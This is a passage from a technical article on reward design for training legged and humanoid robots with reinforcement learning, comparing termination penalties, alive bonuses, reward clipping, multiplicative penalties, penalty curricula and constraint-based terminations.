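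Noise of this size can also slow improvements to the gait. PPO software usually divides the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, so if falls account for most of the variation, everything else has less influence on the update. In the earlier example, reducing the flailing robot's bounce for one step raised its return by 0.007, which is 2.5 per cent of the standard deviation with a penalty of 4 but 0.05 per cent with a penalty of 200.

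Replacing the penalty with an equivalent bonus leaves the sharp drop in value at a fall just as large, because upright states become worth more while the fallen state stays at zero. The drop may be easier for the critic to fit because the high value appears in nearly every sample, but this would help learning without changing what the robot is trained to do.

A large penalty can also make the robot too cautious. Because the penalty is equivalent to a per-step bonus, it can favour standing still for the same reason that a large bonus can. In the fall-risk example, standing overtook walking at a bonus of 1.11 per step, which corresponds to a penalty of about 110.

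The effect is noticeable even with the H1's moderate penalty. Suppose the robot is commanded to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, counting only the tracking terms and the penalty. Perfect walking earns 2 per second, and standing still earns 1.02, nearly all of it for not turning. Without the penalty, walking is worth more than standing still if the robot lasts longer than 2.1 seconds between falls. The penalty raises that threshold to 6.1 seconds. A trained H1 should last that long on flat ground, but perhaps not on difficult terrain.

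Reda and colleagues' experiment with survival bonuses gives indirect evidence about penalty size. With γ = 0.99 and bootstrapping at time-outs, the bonuses that led to falling, walking and standing still would be equivalent to termination penalties of 0, 99 and 495, respectively. Those penalties would define the same best policies, but TD3 might not learn the same behaviour from them, because its critic's initial value estimates would have different errors.

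### Robots that halt before an obstacle

A robot can be too cautious even if its reward contains no termination penalty. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to walk, climb and vault using a depth camera. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. It never learned to cross with the usual velocity-tracking reward alone.

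Chen and colleagues say the robot halts because it avoids falls and the tracking reward doesn't overcome that avoidance. They don't blame a termination penalty, and their list of reward terms doesn't include one. A robot that falls loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. They reduce that loss slightly with a lenient rule for tipping over. Once the robot tilts more than 63 degrees, the episode has a 1 per cent chance of ending on each step, so the robot has about 100 steps on average to recover. But a hard enough impact on the torso usually ends the episode at once.

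Under this reward, a robot that halts when commanded to walk straight ahead still earns the full 2 per second for not turning and 1.1 per second for keeping its torso upright. Perfect velocity tracking would add only another 2 per second.

Other researchers have dealt with this by rewarding the robot for approaching a target position, but Chen and colleagues' robot cannot measure its position over time. They instead added a reward of 1.5 per second, which they call a velocity-slack bonus, whenever its forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The robot can slow down for an obstacle without losing the bonus, but loses it if it stops.

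The fall-risk formula from the previous section shows why the wide range of speeds matters. The table gives how long a robot must go between falls, on average, for crossing to be worth more than standing still. It assumes a command of 1 metre per second, γ = 0.99, 50 steps a second and a tracking function as wide as Rudin and colleagues', and it leaves out the penalties.

| Speed while crossing | Without the slack bonus | With the slack bonus |
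|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 3.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 25 s | 3.6 s |

Without the slack bonus, a robot that crosses slowly earns hardly more reward than one that stands still, so even a small risk of falling outweighs the gain. Crossing is worth the risk only at close to full speed, which is especially hard to reach on stepping stones. With the bonus, a slow crossing is worthwhile at almost the same risk of falling as a fast one was without it.

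An alive bonus would have made the halting worse, and there was no termination penalty to remove.

With the slack bonus, Chen and colleagues' final policy crossed stepping stones and balance beams in 99.9 per cent of simulated trials. This shows that the complete system overcame the halting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because their main comparisons vary the training stages, the network's memory and the reference motions while keeping the reward the same. The evidence that the bonus was responsible is their observation that the policy never crossed under the tracking reward alone.

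## Keeping the total reward from going below zero

An alive bonus or a termination penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the robot's losses, and a size that works for one robot can fail for another. Designers can avoid choosing this number by ensuring that no step has a negative reward. They can replace a negative total with zero, or let the penalties scale the positive reward down instead of subtracting from it. Either way, the robot has no losses to escape by falling. Unlike an alive bonus, however, both methods also change what the robot is trained to do while upright.

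### How the code clips a negative total

In LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, a loop adds up the weighted reward terms and logs each one. After the loop, if the setting `only_positive_rewards` is on, the code replaces a negative total with zero. It then adds the termination penalty.

For the flailing robot from the earlier calculations, the log records every penalty in full, but the learning algorithm receives 0 on each step instead of −0.023.

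LeggedGym-Ex is actively developed and gained support for two more robots in February and March 2026. Its *legged_robot_config.py* turns clipping on by default and sets the termination weight to zero, so a designer who changes neither setting trains with clipping and no penalty for falling.

If the code subtracted the termination penalty before clipping, clipping would remove most of the penalty. With Rudin and colleagues' weights, perfect tracking earns 0.03 per step, so a fall could lower that step's reward by at most about 0.03, however large the penalty.

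A designer can make this mistake without changing the order. In LeggedGym-Ex, the loop skips only the term named `termination`, so a custom term named `fall` would go through it like any other. With a weight of −200, `fall` should subtract 4 when the robot falls, but after clipping it subtracts 0.03 or less. The package's guide to custom rewards also shows a version of the function that ends after the clipping line, so anyone who copies it into a new robot's code has to add the termination penalty back.

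Rofunc, a robot-learning package, includes NVIDIA's code for training ANYmal on rough terrain. That code has no setting to turn off clipping, but it also adds the termination penalty after clipping and exempts time-outs from it. *宇树RL代码分析* (2025), a Chinese-language walkthrough of the training code published by the robot maker Unitree, says that this code also adds the termination reward after the other terms. Unitree's termination function exempts time-outs too.

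### What the robot is now trained to maximise

Let $R_t$ be the original reward on step *t*, *T* the number of steps before a fall and *P* the termination penalty, which may be zero. With clipping, training maximises

$$J_+ = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t \max(0, R_t)\; -\; \gamma^{T-1}P\right]$$

The clipped reward can also be written as

$$\max(0, R_t) = R_t + \max(0, -R_t)$$

In this form, clipping is a kind of alive bonus whose size changes from step to step. It raises a negative total to exactly zero and adds nothing to a positive one. The designer doesn't have to estimate the loss in advance, and the bonus disappears as the robot improves.

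Since no step has a reward below zero, the return from staying up can't be negative, and falling can at best match it. Any termination penalty above zero makes falling worse than staying up. Without clipping, the penalty had to be above 2.3 for the flailing robot.

A constant alive bonus adds the same amount to the return of every robot that stays up, but clipping the total reward at zero adds more for robots that lose more. Suppose one robot loses 0.8 per second on every step and a smoother one loses 0.2. With γ = 0.99, their original returns differ by 1.2. An alive bonus keeps that difference, while clipping makes both returns zero.

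The consequences below follow from the formula. They indicate which way clipping pushes a policy, but measuring how far the policy moves requires training runs.

### When every total is below zero

If the total reward is negative at every step, clipping makes the return zero whether the robot falls or stays up, and small improvements earn no reward. Reducing the flailing robot's bounce from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second raised its unclipped return by 0.007 per step. The total is still negative after that improvement, so with clipping the gain is zero. Even if the robot stopped bouncing, its rocking alone would keep the total below zero.

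The scripted behaviours from the earlier section show the same thing. Clipping raises the return of the rough walk from −1.6 to 0, if all its steps are alike. The return for lowering the trunk to the ground rises from −0.3 to 0, and for the free drop from −1.7 to about 0.01. The rough walk now does as well as sinking to the ground, but no better. Standing still keeps its return of 0.8 and is the only one of the four that earns a useful amount.

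Real rewards vary from one time step to the next, so a robot can still learn from clipped rewards when its average total is negative. Suppose that the flailing robot's total is normally distributed, with an average of −1.17 per second and a standard deviation of 1. About 12 per cent of its steps then have a positive total. The average clipped reward is 0.06 per second, and the return from staying up is about +0.12, compared with −2.3 without clipping. This weakly rewards staying up and reinforces whatever the robot did on the steps with a positive total. Under a plain forward command, those are mostly steps on which it happened to be nearly still, because the turning term rewards a robot that isn't turning. Clipping may therefore lead a robot to learn to stand before it learns to walk.

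If there are almost no good steps, the policy can still change. With no rewards, any differences between advantages come from errors in the critic's estimates. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation scales these errors up to the usual size of advantages, so the policy can drift at random until the critic settles at zero. The exploration bonus, which has a default weight of 0.01 in LeggedGym-Ex, also makes the robot's actions more random when there is no reward to counter it.

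A termination penalty gives the robot a reason to stay up again, because the code applies it after clipping. The package's guide suggests weights from −1 to −10, which become deductions of 0.02 to 0.2 when multiplied by the time step. With a deduction of 0.2 and every other reward at zero, falling now gives a return of −0.2. Falling half a second later gives −0.156 after discounting, so the delay raises the return by 0.044. The robot still has no incentive to move smoothly while balancing if all the totals before clipping are negative, because they are all raised to zero however violently it moves.

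Clipping is therefore most useful when the original reward is negative on average but positive on a fair number of steps. If it is negative almost everywhere, the designer has to reduce the penalties or add a positive term, such as an alive bonus applied before clipping. The bonus would raise totals above zero, so clipping would no longer erase the differences between them.

### Penalties that no longer cost anything

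On a step with a positive total, an extra 0.01 of penalty lowers the reward by 0.01. Once the total reaches zero, further penalties have no effect. A violent movement can therefore reduce the reward on one step by at most the positive reward for that step, which covers 0.02 seconds of walking.

Under Rudin and colleagues' penalty on joint acceleration, a single sharply accelerating joint can cancel the whole reward for perfect tracking. At ten times that acceleration, the penalty is a hundred times as large, but the clipped reward is still zero. A designer who included the penalty to protect the real robot's gearboxes therefore loses most of its effect on the movements that would harm them.

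The rough walk's positive terms add up to 0.72 per second and its penalties to 1.51, so clipping sets its total reward to zero. The robot would have to reduce its joint acceleration from 10 to about 5.8 radians per second squared before further smoothing increased the reward. Until then, better tracking doesn't increase it either, unless the improvement is large enough to bring the total above zero.

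Raising a penalty's weight can also have less effect than the designer expects. In an earlier example, the weight on vertical velocity rose from 4 to 20. The table gives the reward per second for a robot that tracks its command perfectly, has no other penalties, and bounces regularly, with its vertical speed rising and falling smoothly.

| Root-mean-square vertical speed | Original reward | Clipped reward |
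|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | +1.30 | +1.30 |
| 0.3 m/s | −0.30 | +0.43 |
| 0.6 m/s | −5.70 | +0.21 |

When the robot bounces at 0.3 metres per second, it loses reward overall, but its total is positive near the top and bottom of each bounce, where it hardly moves vertically. Clipping keeps these positive totals and replaces the negative ones with zero, so the gait scores better than lying down instead of worse. With clipping, doubling the bounce speed to 0.6 metres per second lowers the reward by 0.22 instead of 5.4.

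The calculation suggests that clipping can hide an excessive penalty weight. With clipping, a robot that would otherwise fall may walk anyway, so the designer may not notice the problem and may keep a weight that has little influence on the worst movements.

### Why clipping favours bursts

When a step's total reward is clipped at zero, a policy can earn more by concentrating its penalties in a few steps. Suppose one robot alternates between rewards of +1 and −1, and another earns a steady 0.2. Clipping raises the first robot's average from 0 to 0.5 per step, so it now earns more than the second, whose average stays at 0.2.

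| Behaviour | Average original reward | Average clipped reward | Original return, γ = 0.99 | Clipped return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.3 |
| Steady 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |

Under the original reward, the steady robot is much better. With clipping, the alternating robot earns two and a half times as much as the steady one, because clipping raises the reward for its bad steps to zero and leaves the reward for its good steps unchanged.

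Because max(0, *R*) is a convex function of *R*, more variation around the same average reward can raise the clipped average but never lower it. If the total reward is normally distributed around zero, the clipped average is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. A robot that can't raise its average total reward could therefore still earn more clipped reward by becoming more erratic.

Suppose a robot trained with Rudin and colleagues' reward tracks its command perfectly but takes very short steps, so that each foot lands after 0.1 seconds in the air. The air-time term subtracts 0.016 for each landing, on the time step when it happens. If the four feet land on four different time steps, every total stays positive and the robot loses 0.064 altogether. If they all land on the same time step, the total would be −0.034, but clipping raises it to zero, so the robot loses only the 0.03 it would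 have earned for tracking. Without clipping, it would lose 0.064 either way. With clipping, the robot therefore earns more by hopping on all four feet than by shuffling with the feet taking turns, although the designer wrote nothing about the order in which feet should land.

How much a real policy can gain in this way depends on the robot's mechanics. A burst helps only if the violent step makes the calm steps better, or at least no worse, and a robot that moves violently for one step usually spends the next few recovering. Most penalties also grow with the square of the movement, so fitting the same movement into half the time raises the total penalty. Whether clipping removes more penalty than this adds depends on how large the penalties already are, as the comparison with multiplicative penalties below shows.

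### Logs that don't add up to the objective

Without clipping, the expected return is the sum of the expected returns from each reward term. If the logs show a tracking reward of 1.0 and a torque penalty of 0.3, the two terms together contribute 0.7 to what the algorithm maximises. With clipping, the logged terms may not add up to the return the algorithm receives. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a tracking reward of 1, and penalties of 0.5 on the first step and 3 on the second. The logs show +2 for tracking and −3.5 for penalties, a total of −1.5. The algorithm receives +0.5 on the first step and 0 on the second, a total of +0.5.

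Each term now counts only on steps where the total is positive, so its influence depends on all the others. In the example, raising the tracking reward on the second step from 1 to 1.5 would change the logged tracking reward but not the return. A designer who sees a large negative average for a penalty can't tell whether training is pushing the policy to reduce that penalty.

LeggedGym-Ex and Rofunc both log each reward term as it was before clipping. *宇树RL代码分析* lists Unitree's code, in which the training loop computes the overall mean reward from the rewards that the simulation returns, averaging the episode totals over the last 100 finished episodes. If clipping is on, those rewards are clipped, so the plot of mean reward and the plots of the individual terms describe different objectives. The mean reward and the sum of the logged terms can even have opposite signs.

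The debugging routine in LeggedGym-Ex prints the unweighted mean of each reward term before clipping and, on the last line, the mean total after clipping. Multiplying each term's mean by its weight and adding the results gives the mean total before clipping, which will differ from the last line whenever some robots' totals have been clipped.

The gap between the two kinds of log shows how much reward clipping adds. Suppose the logged terms add up to −0.10. The software divided them by the maximum episode length of 20 seconds, so the reward before clipping was −2.0 per episode. If the mean reward is +1.5 and there is no termination penalty, clipping added about 3.5 per episode. This is only an estimate, since the two averages may cover slightly different episodes. Counting the steps whose total was negative before clipping is more reliable and takes one extra line of code.

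Clipping also makes the mean reward misleadingly high. Without a termination penalty, the mean can never be negative, so even a robot that only flails starts at zero and appears to improve from there.

### How much a finished policy can lose

Clipping does little harm to a policy that has few negative steps by the end of training. Let *B* be the expected discounted refund that the trained policy receives, and suppose that this policy really is the best one under the clipped reward. Its clipped return is at least as high as that of any other policy, and a policy's clipped return is never below its original return. It follows that

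$$J_0(\text{best possible}) - J_0(\text{trained}) \le B$$

The trained policy's shortfall under the original reward can't exceed *B*, the discounted amount that clipping adds to its return. If 2 per cent of its steps have a negative total reward, averaging −0.01, *B* is 0.02 with γ = 0.99. A decent gait that receives a reward of 1 per second has a return of 2, so clipping has lowered the return under the original reward by at most about 1 per cent. If *B* is instead 1 or more, the robot might be exploiting the clipping, and its gait deserves a closer look.

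The bound does not help a policy that stopped improving too early. A robot that has settled on standing still may have no steps with negative total reward and still be far from the best gait.

Comparing runs with and without clipping would test its effects. Both sets of runs should use the same random seeds and no other fix, and the designer should score all the policies on the original, unclipped reward. The time to the first stable gait would show whether clipping helps early in training. The size of the worst joint accelerations and impacts would show whether it does harm by the end, since extra penalties have no effect once the reward is clipped to zero. An average reward could hide that harm. If the unclipped runs never learn to stay up, a third set that starts with clipping and later switches it off would separate the late effect from the early one.

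### Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor

A designer can also keep the reward above zero by multiplying. The positive terms are added up as before, and the penalties determine a factor between 0 and 1 that scales the result. Ji and colleagues (2022) used an exponential for the factor, and Margolis and Agrawal (2022) used the same form in *Walk These Ways*. If $r_+$ is the sum of the positive terms and *p* is the total size of the penalties, the reward is

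$$r = r_+\,e^{-kp}$$

The constant *k* sets how strongly the penalties reduce the positive reward. A total penalty of 1 removes 63 per cent of that reward when *k* = 1 and 10 per cent when *k* = 0.1.

The table compares all three versions of the reward on the scripted behaviours, again with γ = 0.99 and a plain forward command.

| Behaviour | Original return | Clipped | Exponential, *k* = 1 | Exponential, *k* = 0.1 |
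|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Rough walk | −1.6 | 0 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Lowering the trunk to the ground | −0.3 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Dropping freely | −1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Under the exponential, the rough walk scores higher than either kind of fall, while clipping gives all three nearly the same score. Below *k* = 0.23, the rough walk also scores higher than standing still, because it gets more reward for tracking and the lower *k* reduces the share that the penalties remove. Neither an alive bonus nor a termination penalty can move the rough walk above standing still. But lowering *k* partly works by weakening the penalties, and a designer could get the same ranking under the original reward by multiplying every penalty weight by 0.14 or less.

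The exponential factor never reaches zero, so improvements always raise the reward. For the flailing robot, $r_+$ is about 0.027 per second and *p* is 1.2, which gives a reward of 0.008 with *k* = 1. Reducing the bounce from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second raises the reward by 43 per cent. The absolute gain is tiny, but PPO usually rescales the advantages, so the relative gain may matter more. With a total penalty of 20 per second, however, the factor is about two billionths, and the reward is in practice as flat as a clipped one.

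### The price of a penalty depends on how well the robot is doing

In a plain sum, an extra penalty of 0.1 always costs 0.1. Under the exponential, the cost of a small increase in *p* is

$$-\frac{\partial r}{\partial p} = k\,r_+\,e^{-kp} = k\,r$$

An extra penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the robot's current reward. With *k* = 1, an extra penalty of 0.1 lowers the flailing robot's reward by about 0.0008 per second. A robot with perfect tracking and a total penalty of 0.3 earns 1.11 per second, and the same extra penalty lowers that by 0.106, a reduction more than a hundred times as large.

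Early in training this is an advantage, because the penalties don't overwhelm a robot that can't yet walk. Their effect grows as tracking improves, without a schedule. The drawback is that they also weaken whenever a trained robot stops tracking well. If a shove sends it sideways while it is supposed to walk and turn, it loses most of its positive reward, so using extreme torques lowers its total reward only slightly. A designer who wants gentle movement in those moments would need some positive reward that doesn't depend on tracking, such as an alive bonus inside $r_+$.

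The trade-off between tracking and smoothness also changes. On a single step, accepting an extra penalty $\Delta p$ increases the total reward if the positive reward grows by a factor of more than $e^{k\Delta p}$. Doubling the positive reward therefore offsets an extra penalty of 0.69 with *k* = 1 and 6.9 with *k* = 0.1, whether the positive reward goes from 0.02 to 0.04 or from 0.7 to 1.4. Under a plain sum, going from 0.02 to 0.04 would offset an extra penalty of only 0.02.

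As with clipping, the return is no longer a sum of separate returns for each term. Each penalty's effect depends on the positive terms and on the other penalties, so the logged values of the individual terms don't add up to the objective.

### Two mistakes that change the result

The formula is safe only if $r_+$ can't be negative. Rudin and colleagues' air-time term can take either sign. If a designer places it among the positive terms and the flailing robot lands a foot after 0.3 seconds in the air, the landing subtracts 0.4 per second on that step, so $r_+$ is about −0.37. With a penalty factor of 0.30, the reward is −0.11. Larger penalties would bring the reward closer to zero, so the robot would gain by moving more violently. The negative reward also brings back the incentive to fall. The designer can prevent both problems by setting negative air-time values to zero or counting them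 as penalties.

The other mistake involves the time step. Multiplying every weight by 0.02 is harmless in a plain sum but weakens the penalties in an exponent. The rough walk's penalties come to 1.51 per second but only 0.03 per step, so with *k* = 1 the factor is 0.97 instead of 0.22. A designer who applies the exponential after scaling needs *k* = 50 to get the intended effect, or *k* = 200 if the policy runs at 200 steps a second.

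### Bursts under the exponential

The exponential also rewards a robot for concentrating its penalties. If the positive reward is 1 on every step, a robot with a penalty of 0 on one step and 2 on the next earns more in total than a robot with a penalty of 1 on both.

| Penalties | Average original reward | Average clipped reward | Average with exponential, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
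| 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

The two robots score the same under the original reward, but the uneven one scores higher under both fixes. With the exponential, its advantage depends strongly on *k*. At *k* = 0.1, the uneven robot averages 0.909 and the other 0.905, so a small *k* almost removes the incentive to be uneven, but it also weakens the penalties.

These examples hold the total penalty fixed. A robot that must produce a certain amount of movement faces a different choice, because most locomotion penalties grow with the square of the movement. Let *x* be the size of the movement on a step and *x*² its penalty, with a positive reward of 1.

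| Movement on two steps | Average original reward | Average clipped reward | Average with exponential, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0 and 2 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The first two rows have the same total movement, and so do the last two. The original reward scores the even pattern higher in both pairs. Both fixes also score it higher for gentle movements, but they score the burst higher for violent ones. The exponential switches when *kp* is around one half. A finished policy with small penalties should therefore still get more reward for moving smoothly. The risk of bursts is greatest early in training, when penalties are large, and in a policy that never gets beyond that stage.

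### Limiting the penalty itself

Another way to keep the exponential from collapsing is to put an upper limit on the individual penalties. *Walk These Ways* trains the four-legged Go1 to walk at a commanded speed and in a commanded style, including step frequency, body height and how high the feet swing. *机器人强化学习入门笔记(五)*, a Chinese-language guide to the project, reproduces the code for two penalties that keep the feet to the commanded rhythm. For each foot, the software calculates a number *C* that is near 1 when the foot should be on the ground and near 0 when it should be in the air. If *f* is the force on the foot and *v* its speed, the penalties for one foot are

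$$(1-C)\left(1-e^{-f^2/\sigma_f}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad C\left(1-e^{-v^2/\sigma_v}\right)$$

The first penalty applies when a foot that should be swinging presses on the ground, and the second applies when a foot that should be standing slides. The constants $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_v$ set how much force or speed is too much. The code averages each penalty over the four feet.

Each bracket is at most 1, and *C* and 1 − *C* add up to 1, so the two penalties together can't exceed 1 before weighting. With a weight of 1 on both and *k* = 1, they reduce the positive reward by at most 63 per cent, even if every foot does the wrong thing. Squared penalties, such as the one the guide also lists for feet that swing too high or too low, have no such limit.

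The limit has a drawback similar to clipping's. Once the force on a swinging foot is well above the level set by $\sigma_f$, more force adds almost nothing to the penalty. This penalty trains the robot to get the rhythm right, but a separate term has to discourage hard impacts.

### A product reward built on survival

Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, used a product without an exponential. They trained two small simulated robots, the two-legged Bolt and the four-legged Solo, to run at constant speeds between 0.6 and 2.1 metres per second. Their reward is

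$$r = r_S\left(1-\frac{\lVert\tau\dot q\rVert}{\lVert\tau_{max}\dot q_{max}\rVert}\right)\left(1-\frac{\lVert\tau\rVert}{\lVert\tau_{max}\rVert}\right)$$

Here τ stands for the joint torques and $\dot q$ for the joint velocities, so the first bracket falls as the robot uses more mechanical power and the second as it uses more torque. A robot using half its maximum power and half its maximum torque receives 0.25 per step. The survival term $r_S$ is 1 while the robot stays close to a reference motion and 0 otherwise.

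The reference motion comes from a point mass bouncing on a spring, a simple model of how animals run. The episode ends as soon as the robot's centre of mass strays too far from this motion in height, sideways position or velocity. In the example that Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues give for Bolt at 2.1 metres per second, the height can differ by about 6.6 centimetres.

The reward contains no term for tracking speed, because a robot moving at the wrong speed soon leaves the permitted range, which ends the episode and stops the reward. The robot therefore cannot keep collecting reward by standing still, as it can with an ordinary alive bonus. The positive part of the product is always exactly 1 while the episode lasts, so changes in it never alter the effect of a penalty.

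Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues chose a positive reward so that the policy would learn to stay within the range for as long as possible. They used γ = 0.995 at 200 steps a second, which gives a horizon of about one second. Even an inefficient gait that receives 0.25 per step has a discounted total reward of 50 if it never leaves the range, so leaving early to save torque never increases the total.

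The brackets fall in proportion to torque instead of its square, which affects how evenly the robot spreads its effort over time. If its joints always move at half their maximum speed, using half the maximum torque on every step gives a reward of 0.375, while alternating between a quarter and three quarters of the maximum gives an average of 0.406. The product therefore slightly favours uneven effort, whereas a squared torque penalty would favour even effort. This may suit running, because a leg has to push hard during its short contact with the ground and can relax in the air.

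They report realistic and energy-efficient gaits on both robots. The reference motion only loosely constrains the path of the centre of mass, so the policy has to learn how to coordinate the legs. Without such a reference, a survival term can't specify a speed, and the designer has to return to multiplying penalties by a tracking reward.

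## Introducing penalties later or turning them into constraints

Clipping and multiplicative penalties change how the reward terms combine on each step. A designer can instead keep the weighted sum and raise the penalty weights gradually during training, an approach called a *penalty curriculum*. The designer can also take most of the penalties out of the sum and turn them into limits, such as a maximum joint torque, or leave the reward unchanged and let the episode continue after the robot falls.

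### A fixed schedule for the penalty weights

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal to follow commanded velocities. They multiplied every penalty by a factor *k* but left the tracking terms at full size. The factor started at 0.3, and after each training iteration they raised it to a power slightly below 1:

$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k_j = 0.3^{\,0.997^j}$$

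Raising a number between 0 and 1 to such a power makes it slightly larger, so *k* climbs towards 1 without ever reaching it.

They wanted to stop the robot from standing still, which they describe as a good local minimum when the penalties on motion are high. With low penalties, the robot moved, but unnaturally. They advise choosing a starting value of *k* that prevents standing in the first hundred iterations, and a rate of increase that brings it to about 0.9 or higher by the end of training.

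The table applies their schedule to Rudin and colleagues' weights and a plain forward command. The flailing robot, the rough walk and the stand are the ones scored earlier. The smooth gait tracks the command perfectly and has penalties of 0.3 per second at full weight.

| Iteration | *k* | Flailing | Rough walk | Standing | Smooth gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.33 | +0.26 | +0.49 | +1.41 |
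| 100 | 0.41 | −0.46 | +0.10 | +0.48 | +1.38 |
| 200 | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.06 | +0.47 | +1.34 |
| 500 | 0.76 | −0.89 | −0.44 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | −1.10 | −0.70 | +0.43 | +1.22 |

The rough walk's total reward stays positive for about 160 iterations. If the robot has learned a smoother gait by then, the rising penalties do little harm. If it hasn't, sinking to the ground scores higher than continuing to walk. The flailing robot loses reward from the start, and *k* would have to be below 0.023 to prevent that.

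With these weights, the rough walk scores better than standing only when *k* is below 0.14, so a starting value of 0.3 is also too high. If *k* started at 0.1, the same rule would raise it past 0.14 after 53 iterations. A suitable starting value therefore depends on the weights, and copying 0.3 into another project may not help.

If $J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected return from the unscaled terms and $J_{\text{pen}}$ the expected discounted total of the penalties, training at any moment maximises

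$$J_k = J_{\text{task}} - k\,J_{\text{pen}}$$

At *k* = 1 this is the original reward, so the schedule no longer affects how policies rank, though it can still affect which policy training finds. If training stops at *k* = 0.9, the robot has learned under penalties 10 per cent lighter than the designer specified.

The incentive to fall can return for the same reason. A gait's total reward turns negative once *k* exceeds the ratio of its positive reward to its full penalties. In the earlier example with a weight of 20 on vertical velocity, the best gait earned 1.5 per second and lost 1.8 to penalties, so its total would turn negative once *k* passed 0.83. Under this schedule, the robot could walk for over 600 iterations and then learn to stand or fall instead. A sudden collapse late in training is a reason to check the total reward at full penalty weights.

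The curriculum also can't help if the unscaled terms are negative. Hwangbo and colleagues report that the usual tracking cost, which grows with the error, is so high early in training that the robot gets more reward by falling. They replaced it with a bell-shaped reward, which stays bounded however large the error is. Their termination penalty of 1 gave little protection, because with γ = 0.9988 it offsets a loss of only 0.0012 per step.

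The resulting policy ran at 1.5 metres per second on the real ANYmal, 25 per cent faster than the robot's previous record. The comparison runs changed the motor model but kept the curriculum, so they don't measure how much the curriculum contributed.

### Raising the weights when episodes get longer

A fixed schedule raises the penalties whether or not the robot has improved. Some humanoid training ties them to episode length instead. He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*, trained Unitree's H1 to copy the movements of a person in front of a camera. Their reward combines terms for matching the person's motion with a long list of penalties, including 200 for termination. *OmniH2O* (2024), which uses their system as a baseline, has a similar reward and multiplies every negative term by a factor *s*:

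$$s \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.9999\,s & \text{if the average episode is shorter than 40} \\ 1.0001\,s & \text{if it is longer than 120} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The factor starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. If the lengths are in steps at the robot's control rate of 50 per second, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.4 seconds.

Going from 0.5 to 1 takes 6,932 increases. If the code makes one adjustment per simulation step, that is about 2.3 minutes of simulated time for each robot, or 289 policy updates of 24 steps. If it makes one adjustment per policy update, that is 6,932 updates. A designer who copies the two multipliers therefore also needs to copy how often the code applies them.

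The advantage over a fixed schedule is that this method can lower the penalties as well as raise them. With Rudin and colleagues' weights, the rough walk's total reward is slightly negative at *s* = 0.5. If the robot responds by falling within 40 steps, *s* declines, and the rough walk's total becomes positive again after about 490 adjustments. For the flailing robot, this would take about 30,800 adjustments, or ten minutes of simulated time at one adjustment per step.

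The published formula also applies *s* to the termination penalty, because that term is negative. The penalty therefore starts at 125, half its full value of 250. If a robot earns no positive reward, halving both the termination penalty and its other losses doesn't change whether falling or staying up gives it the higher return. The reduction helps only because the positive terms stay at full size.

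The rewards for matching the motion are large in *OmniH2O*. Perfect matching earns 164 per step and a fall loses 250, assuming that the software multiplies every term by the same time step. The termination penalty therefore equals the reward for about a step and a half of perfect matching, whereas in the H1 walking configuration discussed earlier it equaled the reward for 100 steps of perfect tracking. The reward for matching the motion probably does far more than the penalty to keep the *OmniH2O* robot upright.

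Episode length is an imperfect measure of whether the robot can handle heavier penalties. If episodes settle between 40 and 120 steps, *s* stays constant, and training may finish without using the original reward. A robot that has learned only to stand can last well over 120 steps, so the rule raises the penalties and makes moving even less rewarding. Logging *s* beside the tracking error would reveal both problems. *OmniH2O* compares learning methods, observation history lengths and numbers of tracked body points, but it doesn't test the effect of the penalty curriculum, so the curriculum's benefit there remains unmeasured.

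### Turning a violation into a chance of losing future reward

Some penalties stand in for limits that the designer already knows. A motor might tolerate up to 3 newton-metres of torque, but a penalty on squared torque does not specify that limit. In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) write such requirements as explicit limits. If the robot exceeds one, the learning algorithm treats the episode as having some probability of ending at that step.

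For each constraint *i*, let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The termination probability is

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

Here $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability that constraint *i* can produce, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the worst violation in each batch of training data. Suppose $c_i^{\max}$ for the torque limit is 2 newton-metres and a joint exceeds the limit by 0.5 newton-metres. If $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, δ is 0.0625.

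The change to PPO takes a few lines of code. After the robots have collected a batch of data, the software calculates δ for each step, multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, and passes δ to PPO in place of the usual yes-or-no termination signal. (One sentence in Chane-Sane and colleagues' paper has the reward multiplied by δ, but their objective and algorithm both use 1 − δ.) In one-step form, the critic's target becomes

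$$y = (1-\delta)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')\bigr)$$

With δ = 0 this is the ordinary target, and with δ = 1 the robot loses the current reward and all later rewards. The simulator doesn't reset the robot when it violates a constraint, so the robot can still gather experience of getting back within the limit.

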